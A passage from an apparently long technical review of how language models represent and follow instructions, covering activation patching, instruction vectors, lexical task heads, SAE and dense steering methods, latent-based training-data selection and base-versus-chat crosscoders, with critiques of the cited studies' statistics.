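They interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The keyword patches support the first half, since later layers evidently don't need to read the keyword again. But the information could be stored at other tokens for several layers before the model uses it. Patches to the final token of the prompt give a little evidence about when that use begins. In Llama 3.1 8B, they have almost no effect before the onset and begin to flip answers shortly after it, which suggests that the information reaches the final token at about that depth.

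The final-token patches never flip as many answers as the keyword patches, and Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the signal is weaker at the final token. This is puzzling because, after the last layer, the next word depends only on the final token's activation, so copying that activation would reproduce the other prompt's answer exactly. Perhaps they patched slightly earlier in the computation.

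Their control experiment is also less informative than it looks. They patched words in the content, such as "sigma", and no answers flipped. But in their example prompts, the content comes before the keyword, and the two prompts are identical up to the keyword. A Llama model's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so these patches replaced activations with exact copies and could not have flipped any answers.

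Another limitation is that most of the pairs don't change the task. "Glyph" and "fruit" are different fields in the same request, and "park" and "river" are different places in the same question. Only letter selection changes the operation, and only from the first letter to the last. The two-hop prompts have the same limitation. Their onset came at about the same layer as in the simple tasks, and Pola and Balasubramanian infer that a more complex procedure doesn't make the instruction take effect deeper in the network. In the example above, however, they swap only the word that selects the field and keep the instruction to give the first letter fixed. The result shows that the model reads the selected field at a similar depth whatever it must do next, but it doesn't show when the model applies the second step.

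### Instruction vectors in OLMo 2

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) changed the task while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. One pair of instructions asks for the comparative or the antonym of an adjective, and the other asks for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. They tested the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models, at three stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

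Each prompt gives the instruction first and the adjective or animal second. An instruction vector is the residual-stream activation at the last token of the instruction, always a full stop or a colon. The model hasn't seen the adjective or animal at that point, so the vector can't contain the answer. To test the vector, Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token and patched the vector into the filler's position. They then measured how far the correct answer rose among the possible next tokens, using the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. If "pink" rises from tenth to second place for a flamingo, the gain is 0.4.

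They patched one or two layers at a time, and also three at a time in the 1B models. The table gives the highest average gains from patching one or two layers in the 1B models, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15. Where several choices of layers tie, it lists only one.

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | layers 1 and 14: 0.16 | layer 3: 0.14 | layers 3 and 14: 0.13 |
| Comparative | layer 1: 0.08 | layer 0: 0.08 | layer 0: 0.07 |
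| Colour | layers 6 and 13: 0.15 | layers 3 and 13: 0.11 | layers 0 and 13: 0.12 |
| Can it fly? | layers 4 and 8: 0.17 | layers 3 and 7: 0.05 | layers 3 and 7: 0.04 |

Every entry includes a layer between 0 and 6, so the model has processed some of the instruction in its early layers, before it reaches the animal or adjective. The gains are modest. An average of 0.17 could mean that 17% of the answers moved from far down the list to first place, or that all of them rose from about 100th to between fifth and sixth. In either case, patching one or two activations at a single token reproduces only part of the written instruction's effect. Patching a third layer raised the best gain only to 0.22, again for the base model on the flying task.

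Before patching, Bigoulaeva and colleagues checked that the models could follow the instructions. They measured exact-match accuracy, which requires the reference answer, and instructional accuracy, which requires only the right kind of answer. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judges instructional accuracy for tasks with many valid answers. A model that answers "smaller" when asked for the comparative of "big" fails the first measure but passes the second. Most models scored above 50% on instructional accuracy for most tasks. The distinction is useful because a model can understand a request without knowing the answer, but instructional accuracy is a loose criterion for antonyms, where any English adjective in its basic form passes, including the one in the question. The patching experiments track the correct answer instead, so a vector that made the model name the wrong colour for every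 animal would gain little credit.

The result that Bigoulaeva and colleagues consider most important is that patching two layers together often has a larger effect than the two separate effects combined. They call this superadditivity:

f(i and j) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

where f is the gain from patching the given layers. If each layer contributed its own independent piece of the instruction, the gains would simply add up. In the base 1B model, patching layers 4 and 8 together gives 0.17 on the flying task. Neither layer alone is among the ten best one- or two-layer choices, the lowest of which scores 0.05, so their separate gains add up to at most about 0.10.

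Other pairs don't behave this way. After DPO, the 1B model gains 0.10 on antonyms from layer 0 and 0.11 from layer 3, but only 0.07 from both together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks, but their statistical test doesn't establish this. They score each sample as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score should be compared with 0.5. The published t-values match a comparison with 50, which would be overwhelmingly significant whatever the data. With 100 samples, a pair that satisfied the inequality exactly half the time would get a t-value of (0.5 − 50)/0.0503, or about −985, and values of this size appear throughout their results.

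Reciprocal rank can also make additive effects look superadditive. Suppose that the correct answer is in fourth place, 3 points behind three other tokens with equal scores, and that each of two patches raises its score by 2. Either patch alone leaves it fourth, so reciprocal rank doesn't change. Together they raise its score by 4 and put it first, a gain of 0.75 in reciprocal rank. Raw scores avoid this problem, but even on raw scores, some pairs have a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the 7B model after DPO, patching layer 0 raises the score of the correct answer on the flying task by 4.05 and patching layer 1 raises it by 3.44, but patching both raises it by only 4.41. Neighbouring layers probably carry much the same information.

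Superadditivity therefore holds for some pairs of layers but not in general. Still, most studies of latents test one component at a time, so they may miss components that have an effect only in combination with others.

The model may still store instructions as directions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a language model to help write 200 rephrasings of each instruction, and a linear probe identified the task from the instruction vector with over 98% accuracy in both base and fine-tuned models. As with SAIF's latents, the probe may partly rely on vocabulary, since most ways to ask for a colour contain the word "colour". But if the result holds, a model can store tasks in a form that a linear classifier can separate without using them additively.

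To study how the model uses the vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from each token to the output in the 1B models, following each attention head only to the token it attended to most. They then counted the paths that by themselves ranked the correct answer in the top 100. These paths started most often at tokens at the end of an instruction. The heads on them were nearly the same across tasks in the first layers but differed more in later ones. The researchers conclude that the vector selects the circuit, or set of components, that solves the task, and that only fine-tuning gives it this role. The patching results for the 1B models don't obviously support the claim about fine-tuning, because the base model's best gain from patching one or two layers equals or exceeds those of the fine-tuned models on all four tasks. With three layers, the fine-tuned models exceed the base model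 only on colour, with 0.18 after SFT and 0.17 after DPO against 0.16 for the base model.

On the flying task, which has a two-sentence instruction, the full stop after the first sentence started more paths than the one at the end. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that the model tends to use the instruction that is complete at that point. But Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, describe punctuation tokens as surprisingly important in general, and note that earlier work identified them as memory aids and as attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Some of the effect may therefore come from the full stops rather than the instructions. Patching in the full stop from an unrelated sentence, or from the other instruction in the pair, would be a stricter comparison than patching in the filler token.

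### Attention heads that name the task

In 2023, Todd and colleagues described function vectors, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson described task vectors, which are similar. Both represent a task that the model has inferred from examples in its prompt.

The lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues found are mostly different attention heads from those that produce function vectors. The researchers read a head's output as words by multiplying it by each token's list of weights, as the model does after its last layer, and looking at the ten highest-scoring tokens. A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of these tokens is on a list of words for the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. It counts for a style of prompt if it meets this condition on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

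These thresholds are lenient, and a word that names the task can sometimes also be part of the answer. Head 7 in layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "French" on prompts that ask for a French translation. Layer 31 is the last of the model's 32 layers, so the head, like SAIF's last-layer latents, can only make the word "French" more likely in the output.

The patching experiments on prompts such as "Japan:" are better evidence than the word lists. Across the 17 tasks, the inserted outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance. A head can also change its output with the task. For example, head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the question is about capitals and "companies" when it is about manufacturers. The researchers studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

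Yang and colleagues found that the answer comes from a separate set of heads from the lexical task heads. They call these retrieval heads, and the heads' outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and those heads raised its score by more. A plausible mechanism is that a retrieval head could bring up many facts about Japan, and the word for the task narrows them to the capital.

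Lexical task heads help to explain why the same request can succeed in one wording and fail in another. Llama 3.1 8B can be four times as accurate at giving antonyms with one prompt as with another. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. As Yang and colleagues added examples to the prompt, accuracy also rose with the number or strength of active heads in 14 of the 17 tasks. When they replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones, some of the failures turned into correct answers. Weak activation therefore causes at least part of the problem, rather than only occurring alongside failure on harder prompts.

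Other failures come from a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended answer is the manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, so that example fits either task. On prompts with this ambiguous example, the heads for manufacturers were weaker and the heads for countries stronger than on prompts with a clear example such as "Gmail: Google".

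### Depth and form compared

The studies find instruction effects at different depths, which may be because they examined different tokens. The instruction vectors in OLMo 2 1B, taken at the end of the instruction, depend mostly on layers in the first half of the network. Yang and colleagues recorded lexical task heads in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the clearest of these heads run from around layer 13 of 32 to the end. The model could encode the instruction at the instruction's own tokens in early layers, then move it to the last token in the middle layers, where the lexical task heads use it. The rise in final-token flips after the onset fits this account, as do the translation latents in layers 10 and 12 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. No one has yet traced a single instruction through all these stages in one model. Since Pola and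 Balasubramanian also used Llama 3.1 8B, one could run their keyword patches on Yang and colleagues' prompts and check whether the onset comes just before the first lexical task heads.

Yang and colleagues describe a task signal that can be read as a word and strengthened by multiplying it, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe one whose parts interact. These findings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues patched all the lexical task heads for a task together and so would not have seen whether the heads depended on one another. They also acknowledge that their method misses any task representation that doesn't translate into words, and that the lexical heads may therefore be only part of the mechanism.

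### From short answers to summaries

These findings may not apply to summarisation. In nearly all these experiments the answer is a single word or letter, so the model needs the instruction only once. To write a summary, it must follow the instruction for dozens of words and can read the request again at each one, so the flip rate might never fall to zero, even in late layers. Summarisation may also have no counterpart to retrieval heads, because a summary isn't a fact the model can look up.

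The results on harder tasks give some reason for doubt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested interpreting metaphors, interpreting indirect answers, counting objects and picking the sarcastic one of two statements. In the fine-tuned 1B models, the best one- or two-layer patches improved the reciprocal rank by at most 0.01 on each of these tasks. The gain on the sarcasm task was 0.14 in the 7B model after SFT, so the poor results may be partly due to the small size of the 1B models.

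The nearest evidence from longer outputs comes from code. Yang and colleagues found heads that promote the words "Python" or "JavaScript" and strengthened the Python heads while Llama was writing JavaScript. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, and at a high strength it repeated the word "Python". A lexical signal can therefore control a long output, but choosing a programming language is more like choosing between French and German than choosing between summarising and translating.

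Pola and Balasubramanian's method could test that second choice directly. Two prompts would contain the same long English article, one ending with "Write a French summary of this text" and the other with "Write a French translation of this text". Both answers would be in French, so a latent or head for French output couldn't explain any difference between them. The experimenter would patch "translation" over "summary" at each layer and measure the length of the output. If summarisation has an onset layer, patches before that layer should produce a full translation, and patches after it should produce a summary.

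## Instruction features used to steer output and select training data

Researchers have used instruction features to make models follow constraints and to select training examples. If either use works, that is some evidence that they identified the features correctly, since a direction unrelated to JSON is unlikely to make a model write JSON. But a method can also work because its direction promotes a helpful word, or because researchers tuned the steering strengths so thoroughly that almost any direction would have helped.

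### Dense instruction vectors

The earlier approach doesn't need an SAE. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a difference of means in four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. The result is called dense because it can change every entry of the activation, whereas an SAE edit adds a few chosen latents. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus a constraint, such as valid JSON output. They took the activations at the last token and scaled the resulting difference to length 1, which gave a direction u. To steer, they changed the activation at every token in one layer:

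z_new = z + cu, with c = m − z · u

where m is the average of z · u on prompts that include the constraint. If m is 8 and the current token has z · u = 3, then c is 5, and a token already at 8 doesn't change. SAIF, in contrast, adds the same strength whatever the activation already contains.

A program checked whether the answers met format constraints, which included the output language. Without a written instruction, the models met the constraint by chance about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction, they met it 60% to 90% of the time even without steering, and adding steering clearly helped only two of the four models. The vectors therefore carry information about the constraint, but steering with them is much less effective than writing the instruction.

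The length vector gives better evidence of a concept. Stolfo and colleagues built it from instructions such as "The answer should be brief", then tested it on prompts that set a limit of one to five sentences. Phi-3 kept to each of the five limits more often with the vector, so its effect doesn't depend on one wording. Without a written limit, raising c from 0 to 40 cut Phi-3's answer to a request for a film plot from 324 words to 23, and the shorter answer still told a complete story. Length is the closest of their constraints to summarisation, though the model had no source text whose main point it had to keep.

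The vector for instructions like "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" made the model more likely to write w, because the difference of means had captured the mention of the word but not the prohibition. Stolfo and colleagues instead built a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which worked. The lowercase vector also promotes words that name the constraint, such as "lower" and "lowest", but it produced many more answers in lower case. Writing the word "lower" wouldn't have that effect, so this vector must contain more than vocabulary.

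### Editing latents to keep a story realistic

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, used SAEs to help a model keep a story realistic, a constraint that no program can check. Their benchmark, FreeInstruct, has 1,212 examples, each with a short story and a user's attempt to break the rule. In one, a girl crashes her sister's bike, and the user adds that she travelled back in time to prevent the accident. The model should continue the story without time travel and without refusing to answer.

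To find latents, they had a language model rewrite stories so that they either followed or broke the rule. They appended the word "realistic" to each version and read the latents at that word. The score of latent p is

Δ_p = (1/N) Σ_j [1(p is on in realistic version j) − 1(p is on in unrealistic version j)]

where "on" means above a threshold. Unlike SAIF's score, this one goes down when a latent fires on the wrong version. They kept the 15 latents with the highest scores and the 15 with the lowest. Since the two versions differ in their content and not in what anyone requests, these latents may distinguish realistic stories from fantastic ones without representing an instruction.

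Zhao and colleagues then tuned the 30 strengths with Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses that model to choose the next setting. The edited model graded its own outputs for compliance and quality, with a penalty for unjustified refusals. The table gives the share of final outputs that GPT-4o judged realistic.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
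|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.227 | 0.307 | 0.340 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.187 | 0.613 | 0.627 |
| SAIF | 0.227 | 0.553 | 0.600 |
| The 30 latents at fixed strengths | 0.210 | 0.847 | 0.773 |
| The 30 latents at tuned strengths | 0.533 | 0.887 | 0.860 |
| Latents chosen at the opening marker | 0.167 | 0.880 | 0.780 |

The method beats the alternatives on all three models and causes few extra refusals. Llama still answered 95% of ordinary requests, compared with all of them before. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the fixed edit did slightly worse than no edit, so the whole gain came from tuning.

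The last row raises a more serious doubt about the larger models. For this variant, Zhao and colleagues read the latents at the marker that opens every text. The model hasn't read any of the story at that point, so the activation should be identical for both versions. Every latent would then score zero, making the choice among them arbitrary. Yet on Gemma 2 9B this variant did almost as well as the full method. Zhao and colleagues also describe performance as collapsing when an unrelated word like "banana" replaces "realistic", but on Llama it fell only from 0.860 to 0.840. Tuning the strengths of 30 random latents would show how much the selection contributes. So far, there is good evidence that selection matters only for the smallest model.

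Most steering methods make it difficult to choose how strongly to steer. One overly strong edit made a model repeat phrases about "the key of keys" when a user asked for a secret key. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such oversteering partly to settings that stay fixed throughout an answer, and proposes adjusting the strength at each step.

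### Choosing training data with latents

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and answers, and a small, well-chosen set may teach it nearly as much as a large collection. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used latents from Gemma 3 12B to choose 100 examples for training other models. They ranked each latent j by

importance_j = μ_j‖w_j‖ / H_j

where μ_j is its average strength over the dataset, ‖w_j‖ is the length of its direction (1 in this SAE), and H_j is the entropy of its strengths when it is on, a measure of how widely they vary. A latent with an average of 2 and an entropy of 4 scores 0.5, while a steadier one with an average of 1 and an entropy of 1 scores 1. They took the top four latents, added one at random for variety, and selected the 100 examples with the highest average strength on these five at the last token.

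They compared this with random selection, training on the full dataset, and two established methods, GRAPE and S2L. GRAPE selects examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L selects examples based on how a smaller model's errors change during training. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of answers that a judge model rates above a reference answer, measured here on 300 requests. The Leaderboard score is an average over six benchmarks.

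| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraChat: AlpacaEval | Leaderboard | Qwen 3 8B, Alpaca: AlpacaEval | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 by latents | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |

On Qwen, latent selection beat random selection on both measures but trailed GRAPE and S2L on AlpacaEval. On Llama, it had the best AlpacaEval score, but 0.95% of 300 is about three answers, and its Leaderboard score was the lowest of the five. Its advantage over random selection also shrank with more data. In preliminary tests on a 3B model, Swift and Psounis combined the two measures in a harmonic mean. Latent selection scored 4.18 against 2.77 for random selection with 100 examples, 2.87 against 2.82 with 1,000, and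 3.82 against 4.42 with 10,000.

Even where the method works, its success is little evidence that the latents represent instructions. Neuronpedia labels the top-ranked latent "possessive 's", and the second and fourth as responding to numbers near quotation marks. The third has no label. None of these labels suggests a request, though they are unreliable and the second latent's label doesn't match its example texts well. In the preliminary tests, selecting 100 examples with the top latent alone worked about as well as selecting them with five latents (4.17 against 4.18).

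The ranking formula makes this outcome likely because it gives high scores to latents that are strong and steady throughout the dataset, without a comparison to ordinary text. A latent for common punctuation could easily rank first. The rankings for UltraChat and Alpaca correlate at 0.91, which Swift and Psounis take as a hint that some features are generally important for instruction-following, but two collections of ordinary English prose might correlate just as well.

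### Steering methods compared

*AxBench* tests detection and steering separately for 500 concepts, which makes it possible to see whether success at one predicts success at the other. The researchers took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 latents, and a language model wrote training examples for the methods that need them. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For steering, the overall score combines the concept rating with two others on the same 0-to-2 scale, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. It is the harmonic mean

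3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 therefore give 1.5, while a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets nothing. The table shows averages over two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
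| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that detects best on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steers far better than any method that adds a fixed direction, although the comparison somewhat favours prompting because developers trained these models to follow prompts. The SAE rows are more informative about features. Choosing a latent by its performance on labelled texts, rather than by its own label, greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

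The benchmark's concepts are mostly shallow. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, well above the labelled latents, and the researchers acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels are skewed towards individual tokens rather than abstract ideas. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about features for a task like summarising.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

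One reason is that a probe's weights can cancel out an unrelated feature, so adding them to the activation changes that feature too. Suppose that a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and that formality, which is unrelated to it, adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). A probe with weights w = (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because w · (1, 0) = 1 and w · (1, 1) = 0. But w equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the activation strengthens the concept and also makes the text less formal. If texts with and without the concept are equally formal on average, the difference between their mean activations is (1, 0). Adding this direction changes only the concept, but it is a worse detector because its score varies with formality. An SAE separates the two tasks by using its encoder to detect the concept and its decoder to supply the steering direction.

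*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model write them. It gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of one of the 20 after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

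A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it does nothing at first, then makes the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model describe a girl and her messy hair. This latent doesn't fire most strongly on the word "hair", so a researcher who read only its top tokens could easily miss what it does. It may fire just before the model writes the word.

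Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580. Even before filtering, the scores were higher than the original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering also removes concepts whose latents fall below the threshold, while LoRA's scores cover all 500 concepts.

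Filtering out latents with low output scores could remove useful instruction features, because a latent can help with a task without directly making any word more likely. Output scores were close to zero throughout the first half of the network, which includes the latents in layers 10 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B that improved translation when doubled.

How well a latent detects a concept sometimes predicts how well it steers output towards that concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched a latent to a tag if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely did so in other posts. Latents chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but less well overall than prompting. The procedure also filtered latents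 by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference.

They chose a separate strength for each latent. Their labels were also simpler, which may explain why prompting improved too. On the concept rating alone, the gap between latents and prompting nearly closed, so the labels seem to describe what the latents do. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* gives less support for selecting latents by statistics. In tests on several tasks, the highest-scoring latents were not the best set for steering, and others whose directions resembled a probe's tended to work comparably well. The Stack Exchange result may also depend on the kind of concept, since a tag such as "baseball" names a topic with its own vocabulary, whereas a request to summarise can concern any topic.

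## Joke and request features that differ between a base model and its chat version

By comparing a base model with its chat version, researchers can look for latents that respond to requests without deciding beforehand what, for example, a request to summarise looks like. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, so anything that only the chat model represents probably has something to do with answering users. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, made this comparison for Gemma 2 2B and found, in one dictionary, a latent that fires after jokes and several that respond to particular kinds of request. There is fairly good evidence that these latents are specific to the chat model, but it is much less clear what the joke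 latent does there.

### One dictionary for two models

Their tool is a crosscoder. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes each token's activation from the same layer of each model, here layer 13 of 26. From the two activations together it computes a single strength for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h_base + e_j^chat · h_chat + b_j)

Here h_base and h_chat are the two activations, e_j^base and e_j^chat are the encoder's weights, and b_j is an offset. The strength is the same for both models, but each latent has two directions, d_j^base and d_j^chat. The decoder uses them to rebuild the two activations, leaving aside a constant offset:

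h′_base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base

h′_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j^chat

A concept that both models represent needs both directions. If only the chat model has the concept, d_j^base does nothing useful, and training should shrink it towards zero. The relative length of the two directions should therefore show which model a latent belongs to. Minder and colleagues measure it with a formula from the original work on crosscoders:

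Δ_norm(j) = ½ [(‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖) + 1]

A latent scores 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long. A length of 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gives ½(0.9 + 1) = 0.95. Latents scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, those at or below 0.1 as base-only, and those at or above 0.9 as chat-only. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

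### How the usual penalty mislabels latents

The original crosscoder enforces sparsity with a penalty on strengths, as a basic SAE does:

L = ½‖h_base − h′_base‖ + ½‖h_chat − h′_chat‖ + μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The crosscoder trained with this loss had 73,728 latents, of which 53,569 were classified as shared, 1,437 as base-only and 3,176 as chat-only. But a latent can end up with a base direction of zero even though the base model has the concept, and Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

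Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty outweighs a concept's small but real contribution to the base activation. Suppose that a concept adds a length of 10 to the chat activation but only 1 to the base activation, that each model has a further error of length 20 at right angles to it, and that μ is 0.04, close to the value in the experiment. Representing the concept in the base model adds a penalty of 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 but lowers the base error term from ½√(20² + 1²) = 10.0125 to 10, a reduction of 0.0125, so training drops the base direction. In the chat model, the penalty is 0.4 and the reduction is ½√(20² + 10²) − 10 = 1.18, so the chat direction stays and the latent looks chat-only.

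In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with two latents, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction. Suppose a single shared latent fires at strength 3 and has a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty, before multiplying by μ, is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. If two separate latents fire at strength 3 with directions of the same length, their combined penalty is 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The loss is the same, so training does not favour the shared latent. A joke concept common to both models could therefore appear as a "chat-only" joke latent with a "base-only" twin.

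Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, that point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fire mostly in different contexts, so the base and chat models may encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

### Latent scaling

To detect mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat direction and measure how much of it the base model contains. They look for the number β that makes the following sum smallest:

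Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^chat − y_i‖²

The sum runs over tokens x_i, and y_i is the activation, or part of one, that the latent has to explain. The solution is

β = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (y_i · d_j^chat) / (‖d_j^chat‖² Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

Suppose the direction has length 1 and the latent fires on two tokens, at strengths 1 and 2. If y · d is 1 and 2 in the chat model, β is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/(1 + 4) = 1. If y · d is 1 and 0 in the base model, because the concept is missing from the second token, β is 1/5 = 0.2. Then ν, the ratio of the base β to the chat β, is 0.2. It would be 0 for a concept absent from the base model, and is around 1 for a shared one.

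They calculate this ratio for two choices of y. For ν^ε, y is the part of the activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct, so a high value indicates complete shrinkage. For ν^r, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and a high value indicates latent decoupling because other latents have already supplied the concept to the base model. A chat-only latent counts as truly chat-specific if ν^ε is below 0.2 and ν^r is below 0.5. The limit for ν^r is looser because overlapping latents raise it even for concepts that only the chat model has.

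Two latents from the original crosscoder show that comparing lengths can be very misleading. Latent 51408 fires on "What do you think about war?" but not on the same question about flowers. Its Δ_norm is 0.964, so its base direction is only 7% as long as its chat direction, but its ν^r of 0.590 is over the limit. Latent 72073, which fires on requests that the model has to reinterpret or clarify, has a lower Δ_norm of 0.903 but passes both tests easily, with a ν^ε of 0.050 and a ν^r of 0.300.

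### Training with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder without the penalty. For every latent on every token in a batch, BatchTopK computes

v = f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

In a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values of v, with k = 100 here, and sets the other strengths to zero, so a single token may keep more or fewer than 100 latents. After training, a fixed threshold on v replaces this selection. BatchTopK doesn't push useful base directions towards zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into twin latents, since the twins take up two of the available places instead of one.

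In this crosscoder, only 134 latents were labelled chat-only and 5 base-only, while 62,373 were labelled shared. The researchers repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, counting a latent as mislabelled if its ν was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Standard penalty: new latents | Mislabelled | BatchTopK: new latents | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
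| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The exact error rates depend on the cut-off. For the first Gemma crosscoder, only 18% of the chat-only latents have a ν^r within the range that covers 95% of the shared latents. But BatchTopK also does better on the strictest test. In the Gemma comparison, 301 of its latents have both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under the standard penalty.

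The length measure must miss many latents that are nearly absent from the base model, since 301 is more than twice 134. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it ranks above a chat latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that BatchTopK crosscoders therefore miss small changes from narrow fine-tuning, which would fit the two zeros in the table. Their version adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ. A feature that BatchTopK didn't find may still be chat-specific, but this criticism doesn't cast doubt on the latents it did find.

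### Latents for kinds of request

Minder and colleagues read texts on which a latent fired at five levels of strength, from barely active to near its maximum. They then formed a hypothesis about the latent and tested it on prompts they wrote themselves. Some of these prompts are nearly minimal pairs. The table shows the highest strength each of three latents reached on such prompts.

| Latent | Prompt | Strength |
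|---|---|---|
| 10925 (summaries) | "Summarize the following text", then a paragraph | 100.6 |
| | "Critique the following text", then the same paragraph | 16.7 |
| 4622 (detailed answers) | "Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake." | 82.2 |
| | The same with "lengthy" | 80.6 |
| | The same with "super short" | 19.9 |
| | The same with "one sentence" | 0 |
| 6583 (information the model lacks) | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 |
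| | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |

The summarisation latent distinguishes between two prompts that make different requests about the same text, a comparison that SAIF didn't make. It therefore can't just be a latent for requests in general or for the subject of the paragraph. The instruction comes before the paragraph, but the latent fires most strongly at the end of the prompt, on the label that marks the start of the model's reply, so it must depend on information that the model has carried forward across the whole paragraph. Like the translation latents in layers 10 and 12, it is in the middle of the network, where later layers can still act on it.

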